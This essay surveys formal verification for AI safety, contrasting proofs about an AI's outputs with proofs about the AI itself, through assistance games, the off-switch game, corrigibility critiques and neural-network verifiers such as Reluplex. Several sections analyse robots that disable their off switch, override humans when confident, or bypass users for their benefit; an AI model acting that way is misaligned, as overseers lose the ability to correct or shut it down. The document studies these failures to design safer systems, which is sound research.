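# Verifying an AI System or Verifying What It Produces

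## Two places to attach a safety proof

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Testing samples a system's behaviour, whereas a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, which is why engineers use proofs for aircraft controllers and microchips. Some researchers want such guarantees for advanced AI but disagree about what to verify. One camp wants to prove properties of the AI's objective, its training or the resulting network. The other treats a capable AI as untrusted and checks each program, plan or control policy it produces before anyone uses it.

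Suppose someone claims that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and supplies the coefficients 1 and −1. A reader can check this in a minute. Since 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53, the number 53 divides both. The coefficients give 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53, so any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides 53 and cannot be larger than it. This argument does not depend on who made the claim, so it holds even if the numbers came from a faulty calculator or a liar.

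The general rule takes two inputs x₀ and x₁, a claimed answer y and coefficients z₀ and z₁. It accepts if y = z₀x₀ + z₁x₁ and y divides both inputs. A wrong answer fails whatever the coefficients are. For the inputs 212 and 159, a claimed answer of 51 fails because 51 does not divide 212. It also fails the first condition, because 212 and 159 are both multiples of 53, so every sum z₀ × 212 + z₁ × 159 is too, and 51 is not.

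A proof can instead cover the *producer*, the system that makes the answers, and show that it is right for every pair of numbers. The difficulty depends on how the producer works. For Euclid's algorithm the proof is short. Each step replaces the larger number with a remainder, which leaves the common divisors unchanged, and the remainders shrink until one is zero. For a neural network the proof would have to account for the effect of millions of learned parameters on every possible input, and the network may be wrong for some pairs.

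In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained networks on this problem. They start from the interactive proof, an idea from complexity theory in which an efficient verifier questions a prover with unlimited computing power, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. The verifier must be complete, meaning that some honest prover can get every correct answer accepted. It must also be sound, meaning that for every input, every wrong answer and every prover, it accepts with probability at most s, a small number fixed in advance. This bound holds even if the prover has access to the verifier's code. In the divisor check, the verifier receives the two coefficients without asking any questions, and s = 0.

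Nobody can expect a trained network to be a perfect prover, so Amit and colleagues use a weaker standard, *verifiability*, which is the probability that the verifier accepts the network's answer on a random input. If verifiability is β and the verifier's soundness error is s, the network answers correctly with probability at least β − s. This guarantee is an average over inputs, whereas the verifier's soundness holds for every input.

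The experiment used a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters and pairs of integers up to 10,000, and tested the network's proofs on 1,000 pairs it had not seen. The main method, Transcript Learning, trains the network to imitate examples that contain the inputs, the right answer and valid coefficients. A reinforcement learning method lets the network write its own proofs and updates it only on those the verifier accepts. Another variant adds the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm to the training examples.

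| Training | Correct answer | Correct answer with accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The network in the top row gets only two in a thousand answers wrong, but a user cannot tell whether a particular answer is one of them. With plain Transcript Learning, the network gives a correct answer but fails to prove it on more than a third of inputs. Those correct answers are wasted, but the verifier, which is the same in every row, accepts no wrong answer from any network. Adding intermediate steps to the training helped most, and those runs took about 75 minutes each, while the reinforcement learning run took a month and four days. The networks also proved more answers than they could have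 by only copying the steps shown in training.

Amit and colleagues say their reinforcement learning method has since spread to the training of large language models, where it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. But training a model against a verifier gives the user no guarantee about a particular answer unless someone also runs the verifier on that answer.

The paper also contains a theorem about the producer. It assumes that the network's agreement with honest transcripts is a concave function of its parameters (so training cannot get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global one), that small changes in the parameters have bounded effects, and that good parameters exist. Given enough examples, Transcript Learning then yields a network whose expected verifiability is at least 1 − ε, for any chosen ε. Amit and colleagues acknowledge that the concavity assumption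 does not hold in general for deep networks. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the 96% in the table, which is a measured result.

So one paper contains both kinds of proof. The theorem is an *agent-level guarantee*, a proved statement about the AI itself (its objective, its training or its trained network). An accepted divisor comes with an *output-level guarantee*, a statement about one thing an AI has produced, proved before anyone uses it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) makes a similar distinction in its review of earlier work, separating self-proving models, whose outputs are checked by a fixed, hand-written verifier, from methods that use machine learning to verify other models or agents.

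### The parts of a guarantee

Greatest common divisors are an easy case, and describing harder ones requires a few more terms. An *artifact* is anything an AI produces that people or machines later use, such as a program, a plan or a design. A *policy* is a rule that determines which action to take in each situation, such as a thermostat's rule for turning the heating on below 18 degrees.

A *specification* is a mathematical statement of what counts as acceptable behaviour. For the divisor problem it is one line: y is the largest integer that divides both inputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI that translates C programs into Rust. There the specification requires the Rust program to be equivalent to the original and free of named classes of security flaw.

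Both examples relate an input to an output. Safety usually concerns what happens afterwards, so a safety proof usually also needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how actions change the world. For example, the specification for a machine that synthesises DNA to order might rule out sequences that help to make a pathogen, but the letters of a sequence alone don't show whether it would help. Somebody has to supply a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, and the proof holds relative to that model.

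The *verifier* is the procedure that establishes, exactly or as a bound, whether a policy or artifact meets the specification. An artifact can come with a *certificate*, evidence that makes its correctness much easier to check. The coefficients 1 and −1 are a certificate. With them, the verifier needs only two multiplications, an addition and two divisions with remainder, and doesn't have to search for the divisor itself. If the certificate is a full formal proof, the verifier can be a *proof checker*, a small program that accepts a finished proof only if every step is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people can write one in a few hundred lines of code. People then need to understand only that code, not how the AI works or even how the proof goes.

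A check is *sound* if it never accepts anything that violates the specification as written. (The interactive proofs above relax this to a small probability of error.) High accuracy on ordinary cases is a much weaker property. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), which studies trained verifiers, warns against a verifier that works well only on familiar kinds of reasoning and asks for one that, on most problems, accepts no false reasoning. This strictness matters because a check that wrongly passes one bad candidate in 10,000 offers little protection against a producer that can submit 100,000.

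Soundness also guarantees only that the output meets the specification as written. A pair of numbers has exactly one greatest common divisor, so only one answer can be accepted. But many different programs may satisfy the same specification, and the producer selects which of them the user gets. If the specification leaves out some property, soundness doesn't protect the user from a bad choice of that property.

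The last component is the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold and that the proof does not itself establish. For the divisor check, it includes the checker's code, the processor's arithmetic, and the fact that the numbers fed to the checker are the ones the user asked about. The processor matters because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues note. The world model usually belongs in the trusted base as well, and they give a simple way to estimate how its errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose a proof shows that a policy meets its specification over n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then we should expect the policy to meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error probability of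 one in a thousand per step and a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37%, even if the proof is flawless.

### What the guaranteed-safe definition leaves open

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a position paper by seventeen researchers, several of whom had been working on separate proposals for provable safety. It groups these proposals under one name, guaranteed safe AI, and one definition, in which a guaranteed safe AI system is a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩. The sets A, O and S contain the possible actions, observations and world states, respectively.

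- π is the policy, a function (O × A)∗ × O → Δ(A). It takes the history of observations and actions so far, together with the newest observation, and returns a probability distribution over the next action. (The star stands for sequences of any finite length, and Δ for the set of probability distributions.)
- m is the world model, a function S × A → P(Δ(O × S)). Given a state and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what the system will observe next and what state the world will be in. (P stands for the set of all subsets.)
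- ψ is the specification. It assigns to each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1.
- V is the verifier, an algorithm that computes or estimates ψ(π, m) and returns a set of possible values. The system qualifies if the result lies in a range that someone has declared permissible.

For example, let ψ be the probability that a warehouse robot gets through a day without hitting anyone. The verifier might return the interval from 0.9999 to 1, and the operator might permit anything above 0.999. The world model returns a set of distributions because some things are hard to predict. A person in the aisle may step left or right, and the model can include both possibilities without assigning them odds, so that the verifier must account for each. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this especially for human behaviour, because they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that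 is both accurate and readable.

The definition is looser than the word "guaranteed" suggests, because it allows a verifier to "estimate", and an estimate need not be sound. The paper ranks verifiers on a separate scale, from no guarantee up to proofs short enough for a human to read.

The tuple also doesn't specify where the AI is, since it has no symbol for a producer or a training process. The mathematics is the same whether π is the trained network that steers the warehouse robot or a controller written last week by an AI that has had nothing to do with the robot since. The guarantee is agent-level in the first case, because the verifier's result is about the AI itself, and output-level in the second, because the result is about the controller the AI wrote.

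Dalrymple and colleagues write that, in the simplest case, the assurance is a formal proof that the AI system "(or its output)" satisfies the specification relative to the world model, which allows either option. They call their approach "agnostic" about how the core AI was created, and add that the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the AI. Elsewhere they lean toward verifying outputs. In a comparison with older proposals for confining an AI, they describe it as a core feature that the AI cannot act on the world directly, because the verifier must first approve every output. Their worked examples include both outputs and systems. The translated program and the AI-designed climate intervention are artifacts that someone can check before use, whereas the self-driving car and the household robot are AI systems in continuous operation.

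Later readers have tended to interpret the proof as applying to outputs. *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an undated entry in an online survey of AI safety research, describes the agenda as a way to get highly trusted outputs from AIs that are not fully trusted. This is a fair summary of one half of the paper, but it leaves out the half in which the proof concerns the AI itself.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a rival approach, which is to extract a readable policy from a trained network and prove its safety directly, without a separate world model. They doubt this approach because the policy may be far more complicated than the world it acts in. For example, a policy that plays chess well is much longer than the rules of chess, which fit on a page. They regard it as an empirical question whether the policy or the world is easier to make readable in a given field. Chess favors their argument because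 its rules are complete and known, whereas nobody has a complete set of rules for a hospital ward.

The work that the paper credits to each author suggests whether they favour proofs about the AI or about its outputs, though the authors do not sort themselves into camps. Stuart Russell's research leads to assistance games, in which an AI must learn from a human what that person wants. The hope is to prove that the AI benefits that person, which would be an agent-level guarantee. Sanjit Seshia also leans towards the agent level, with methods for simplifying neural networks until a prover can handle them and for building proofs into training, although he often states the safety requirement for the whole car rather than for the network inside it. David Dalrymple leans towards outputs. He credits Eric Drexler with a scheme that separates specifying a problem, solving it and checking the solution,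 and Dalrymple's own plan places a gatekeeper between an untrusted AI and the world. Yoshua Bengio is harder to place. He wants a neural network to learn a probability distribution over theories of the world, with bounds on safety that tighten as computation grows. If that network judges another AI's outputs, the check is output-level, but the checker is itself a trained AI. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro would replace neural networks, where possible, with ordinary software that a machine can verify. An AI might write that software from scratch, or a tool might distil it from a network that has already learned the task. In the second case the work begins inside a trained network, but the proof applies to the resulting program.

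## Agents designed to defer to people

The assistance games of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, are the purest agent-level design in the debate. He calls the goal "provably beneficial" AI. The proof covers only the machine's aim, and nobody checks its individual plans. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates the principle that human behaviour is the machine's ultimate source of information about human preferences.

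Designers usually write an objective into a machine, which then pursues whatever they wrote, mistakes included. The specification for Russell's machine is instead whatever the human wants, which the machine has to estimate because it isn't given a finished version.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formally defined the assistance game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which is also their name for the game. (Inverse reinforcement learning means working out someone's goals from their behaviour.) The game consists of a set S of world states, a set of actions for each player (the human and the robot), a rule T for how actions change the state, a set Θ of possible reward parameters, a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), a starting distribution P₀ over states and parameters, and a discount factor γ for later rewards. The human sees the true θ at the start and the robot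 does not. At every step both players receive the same reward, which depends on the true θ.

In one of their examples, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, but the robot starts by treating all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the human makes two paperclips, which she likes best, the robot infers that θ is above one half, estimates it at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips. The total value is 92 × 0.52, or about 47.8. If she makes one of each, and the robot takes this as a sign that she is nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each and the total value is 51. She does better by teaching the robot than by acting as she would alone, although the game does not reward teaching itself.

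Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every such game reduces to a planning problem for a single agent. They also prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. But an optimal pair is the best the players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ, and they warn that finding one does not solve the game in practice. In the example, making one of each helps only if the robot interprets the signal correctly. The theorem applies to a real robot only if both the robot and the person follow their policies in the optimal pair.

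### The off-switch game

The best-known safety result in this framework comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which considers a single decision. A robot has an action in mind but does not know what it is worth to the human, who does know. The robot can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

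Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. A rational human allows the action only when it is good, so deferring to her is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. If she makes the wrong choice with probability p, deferring is worth 8(1 − p) − 4p = 8 − 12p. Deferring is therefore better than acting at once only if p is below 1/3.

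| Robot's belief | Act at once | Defer to a rational human | Defer to a human who errs with probability p | Robot prefers to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% +10, 20% −20 | 4 | 8 | 8 − 12p | while p is below 33% |
| 99% +10, 1% −20 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.9 − 10.1p | while p is below about 2% |
| Certain of +10 | 10 | 10 | 10 − 10p | never |

Under the general theorem, a robot with any belief about the action's value never loses by deferring to a rational human, and it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The gain is the smaller of the expected benefit it would give up by switching itself off (8 in the first row) and the expected harm it would cause by acting at once (4). As the robot becomes more certain, it gains less from deferring and tolerates less human error. A robot certain that the action is worth +10 is indifferent between deferring and acting if the human is rational,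 and overrides her if there is any chance she will make a mistake.

The argument depends on the human's choice carrying information. If the off switch were pressed at random, the robot would learn nothing from it, and waiting could never be worth more than the better of acting and switching itself off.

People rarely err at a fixed rate, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

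Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′ is how fast that probability rises with the action's value. C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. Uncertainty raises the robot's incentive to defer, as long as she is more likely to allow actions of higher value, while confident expectations and frequent overrides lower it. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not defer to the child by offering an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result in a different model, where a robot facing a boundedly rational human leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

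Designers cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Inflating its uncertainty made it defer more but produce less value, and this loss grew with the number of actions available.

These results carry over to a real machine under three premises: the true reward must be among those the robot considers possible, the robot's model of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences must be right, and the machine that engineers build must play the game well. All three premises belong to the trusted base, and critics have attacked each one.

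### When the robot's model is wrong

The critics want a system to be *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes a small game in which programmers may make a sign error. A hidden parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe path is worth 1 to the human, and a risky path is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, the robot's code contains 2 + 52θ instead. The robot is still uncertain about θ, as Russell's design requires, but it values the risky path at 2 or 54 and takes it either way. With probability 5%, the code is wrong and θ is 1, so the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to her average result. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other cases cannot make up for this loss, and her average result is negative whatever she does.

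Adding a shutdown command along the risky path does not help, because the robot treats the command as evidence about θ, and under the faulty formula no value of θ makes stopping worthwhile. This does not contradict the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot's belief is correct. A robot with the wrong formula cannot form a correct belief, however much it observes.

Carey then tries some fixes. If programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command, the human can order the safe path, shut down any robot that disobeys, and expect a value of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the place where the command works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correct robot shut down needlessly. Giving the robot exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works if avoiding the button reduces its reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny gain.

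A designer could respond by giving the robot a prior that allows for a sign error. That handles this error, but the next one might be in the prior itself, the discount rate or how the robot classifies actions. Carey argues that Bayesian reasoning over every possible mistake is intractable, and calls instead for a small shutdown module with verified code that works even when the rest of the system is wrong. The robot would also need a reason to keep the module. This proposal keeps the assistance game, but the most important proof is now about the module, which is ordinary software.

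A robot can be impossible to correct even when its prior includes the right goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. At one stage, the shape the human wants needs only a block on the side, while the other shape needs one on the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that she acts as if she were building alone, so it expects her to place a side block with certainty if she wants the first shape and with probability one half if she wants the other. Seeing a side block therefore raises the probability it gives the right shape from b to 2b/(1 + b). For b = 0.3 this is about 0.46, so the robot still considers the wrong shape more likely and completes it by adding a block on top. If she places a block on top instead, the robot completes the wrong shape by adding the side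 block. A robot that is initially more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape will build it whatever she does, even though it assumes she is perfectly rational.

To solve this problem, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac change the robot's model of the human. The robot assumes that she anticipates its reactions and chooses her moves partly to inform it. She would put a block on top if she wanted the other shape, so when she puts one at the side, the robot can identify her goal at once. They prove that a single round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies for a class of games in which every goal has such a distinguishing move. Earlier researchers worried that a robot of this kind would misread people who are not trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still responds more strongly to human moves than the usual kind of robot does, which leaves people more control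 over the outcome.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether a true reward exists. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, it considers whether some human values lack a common scale. A robot that is unsure which utility function a person has still assumes that she has one, and more data will not correct that assumption. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes allowing incomplete preferences, which drops the requirement that a person can rank every pair of options. A robot would then need another rule for choosing between options she cannot rank.

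### When the robot knows more than the human

An AI that defers to people because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it is no longer uncertain. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of Russell's approach, call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and will listen to people about it, but it has no doubts about making paperclips.

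The off-switch game can be extended to show when this matters. Suppose the robot with the 80% belief can also disable its switch, study the human until it knows what the action is worth, and then decide. This yields 8 minus whatever value is lost by studying her. Against a rational human, deferring also yields 8, so the robot has no reason to disable the switch. If she errs one time in ten, deferring yields 6.8, and the robot prefers to disable the switch if studying her loses less than 1.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that, in their model, the human's choice is the only source of information about the objective. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a loss to an agent with a settled goal, accepts the off-switch game as the strongest reply to its argument. It adds that deference remains "hostage to the information architecture", meaning that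 it depends on where else the agent can learn what the human's choice would tell it.

Defenders can reply that a robot that has learned exactly what people want will do exactly that, so nothing remains to correct. In the extended game, the human does gain when the robot studies her first. This reply works if the robot's prior includes the true reward and its learning is sound. If either condition fails, the robot may finish studying confident but wrong, and its off switch may no longer work. The objection therefore rests on the same kind of failure as Carey's sign error, and good behaviour during the learning period is no evidence that the prior was right.

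Even when the prior is correct and the human is rational, the robot may have private information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has obtained code to delete a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. Legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer, and 5 on version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely.

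If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which yields 1 on average. Under the optimal pair of policies, which yields 7/4, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, so the user can infer from being asked that the code is modern. The user is perfectly rational, but the assistant still bypasses her on legacy code because this serves her better.

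Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the user knows everything it knows. If she knows less than that, giving her more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions, the optimal assistant always asks when the user sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, it runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send messages can also reduce deference if the messages can carry only limited information.

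A wide enough channel removes the problem. If the assistant in the original example could report the type of code, the user could approve only the two good combinations, and always asking would yield 2, more than the best possible outcome without messages. But people would have to understand the whole report, which becomes harder as the AI becomes more capable. The result also assumes that asking causes no loss. In the first row of the table above, a robot that loses more than 4 by waiting will act immediately.

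Garber and colleagues argue that people have reason to object to an assistant that bypasses them for their own benefit, because the payoff in the model may leave out some of what people care about, including things that payoff functions cannot easily express. An assistant that maximises the payoff would then avoid shutdown to pursue a goal that only approximates what people want.

### Assistants and corrigible agents in practice

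Until recently, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed to solve these games exactly and dropped the requirement that the human be rational. The games researchers could solve still had at most about twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

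A human and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks, but only the human sees the plan. Both gain a point when either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point when either makes a mistake. AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict the hidden plan, the human's next action and the value of each situation. It then uses these predictions to plan ahead, with a search procedure adapted from the Go program AlphaZero. The team trained it with a simulated human that combines planning with imitation of the moves five people made in 18 recorded sessions.

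They compared the result with an assistant that imitates an expert human helper, just as chatbots imitate example answers in the first stage of fine-tuning. The building figures below come from games with the simulated human, and the ratings from a study with real players.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Actions the human needed | Helpfulness rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 245 | not applicable |
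| Trained by imitation | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Expert human | not measured | not measured | 4.0 |

AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them. The theory predicts this behaviour for a robot that treats human actions as evidence about the goal. But the experiment included no off switch, so it measured helpfulness without testing whether the assistant would accept being shut down. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with conversations as the game and a second language model judging whether the assistant completed the user's hidden task. That judge would supply the reward, so its errors would distort what the assistant learns to pursue.

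Other researchers no longer rely on uncertainty to produce deference. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when an agent should come under human oversight, given people's limited time, and does not require the agent to learn their preferences. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, rewards deference directly. He proves that no single reward function can make an agent corrigible in every environment with an off switch, an opportunity for the agent to tamper with its own reward, and harmful states that the reward mistakenly scores as good. He therefore gives his agent separate rewards for five things: waiting for the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task.

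The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five rewards, with weights α₁ to α₅ in that order. If task rewards lie between −B and B, the condition for deference is α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅. With B = 20 and weights of 120, 100, 60, 50 and 1, waiting instead of acting gains 240 points on the deference reward. Lying, causing side effects and doing better at the task can together shift the sum by at most 120 + 50 + 40 = 210. The agent therefore waits whatever it believes about the task, even when it is certain, and regardless of who knows more or how often the human errs. In the off-switch game, it would defer in every row of the table.

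It would also ask about every action, so in the file-deletion example without messages it would get 1 instead of 7/4. Corrigibility does not guarantee good results either, since a person may approve something harmful. Nayebi proves that the expected benefit is non-negative, but only by assuming that the human switches the agent off whenever her information favours it and that switching it off does no harm on average.

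Another theorem covers trained agents, which will have learned these rewards imperfectly. For a single decision, the probability that the agent lies, fails to wait or causes avoidable side effects is at most C(ε₁ + 4ε₂). ε₁ is how far its policy falls short of the best one, ε₂ is the largest error in its learned utility over every possible history, and C depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, and the most favourable value of a remaining constant, C is 1/6. To guarantee a failure probability below 1%, even a perfect planner would need a learned utility that is never off by more than 0.015, on a scale from −350 to 200. Tests can estimate an average error but not a maximum. A further theorem, for agents that act over many steps, requires only a small mean-squared error. Nayebi says the remaining difficulty is then whether the training data cover the situations the agent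 will meet. He also proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever stop being corrigible.

The Minecraft experiments show that a theorem about ideal players determines little about a network. Before developing AssistanceZero, Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants on the same game with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The shared reward, hidden goal and simulated human were the same as in their first tests of AssistanceZero, but the basic PPO assistant built 0% of the house and AssistanceZero built 27%. Every theorem about optimal play in that game held in both cases, so a user could not have used them to tell which network she had. An agent-level guarantee for either network would need a proof about its own learned parameters.

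## Proving properties of a trained neural network

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed formula with known numbers, so people can prove things about it as they would about any other formula. Much of the formula is easy to handle because each unit starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs. The difficulty comes from the function the unit then applies to that sum. In many networks this is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0.

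Consider a network with one input and two such units, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where x lies between −1 and 1. The fastest way to bound y is to compute an interval for each unit and add the intervals. Each unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but loose, because no x makes both units output 1. Splitting on the sign of x gives the exact maximum. If x is 0 or more, ReLU(−x) is 0 and y = x. If x is below 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and y = −x. Either way, y is at most 1. A verifier trying to prove y ≤ 1.5 therefore fails with intervals alone but succeeds after a single split.

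A unit is undecided if its weighted sum could be positive or negative. With n undecided units there are 2ⁿ combinations of signs, and the verifier may have to check each one separately. Each check is easy because the network is linear within a combination. Many combinations never occur. In the small network above, for example, x and −x can't both be positive. But no known method quickly rules out the impossible combinations in every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, which means that every known method takes exponential time on some cases. Once someone finds a bad input, anyone can refute a false claim by running the network on it, but a true claim may have no short proof.

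Better bounds reduce the number of splits. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, which gives the true maximum of ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) without any split. But at x = 0 each line is at 1/2, while the unit outputs 0. In a deep network, such gaps can accumulate from layer to layer until the bounds are too loose to prove anything and the verifier has to split.

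### Aircraft collision avoidance

Work on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, established the field. The system's developers first stored its decisions in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. It takes five numbers, including the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

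Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no finite number of simulations covers every point in a continuous range of inputs. Exhaustive splitting was also infeasible, since 300 undecided units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Existing tools could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints. It searches for an input that violates the property. During the search it tolerates assignments in which a unit's output does not match its input, and it repairs these mismatches one at a time. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units produced bounds tight enough to decide all the others. They tested ten properties, including these:

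| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (one of two versions) | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
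| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | not reported |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a fault already seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain that network. Another property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring option when the intruder is distant and slow, failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. Katz and colleagues report that the networks' strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory made this behaviour acceptable, which means the specification was at fault. Reluplex also computes with rounded numbers, and its developers acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness.

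### What verifiers can handle now

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks, each within a 116-second limit. Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours per network for the first property in the table above. One of the three tools ran without a graphics processor, so faster graphics processors do not explain all of the improvement.

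The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds like those above with splitting. It adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds and processes many cases at once on a graphics processor. The table shows some of its results from 2025.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |
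| Image classifier for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many as the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN settled every task on it. Each task was to determine whether slightly changing some pixels of a particular image, from a single pixel up to all of them, could change the label. A transformer's attention mechanism multiplies learned quantities together, and these products are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU is. The transformer benchmark uses shallow, narrow networks to give the tools a chance. It also excludes tasks that simple methods could already prove or refute, so the success rate of 62.5% applies to the harder cases.

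VGG16 is still the largest network in the 2026 competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG16. Each of the 17 VGG16 proofs covers only small changes to one chosen image, so they don't show that the network classifies photographs correctly in general.

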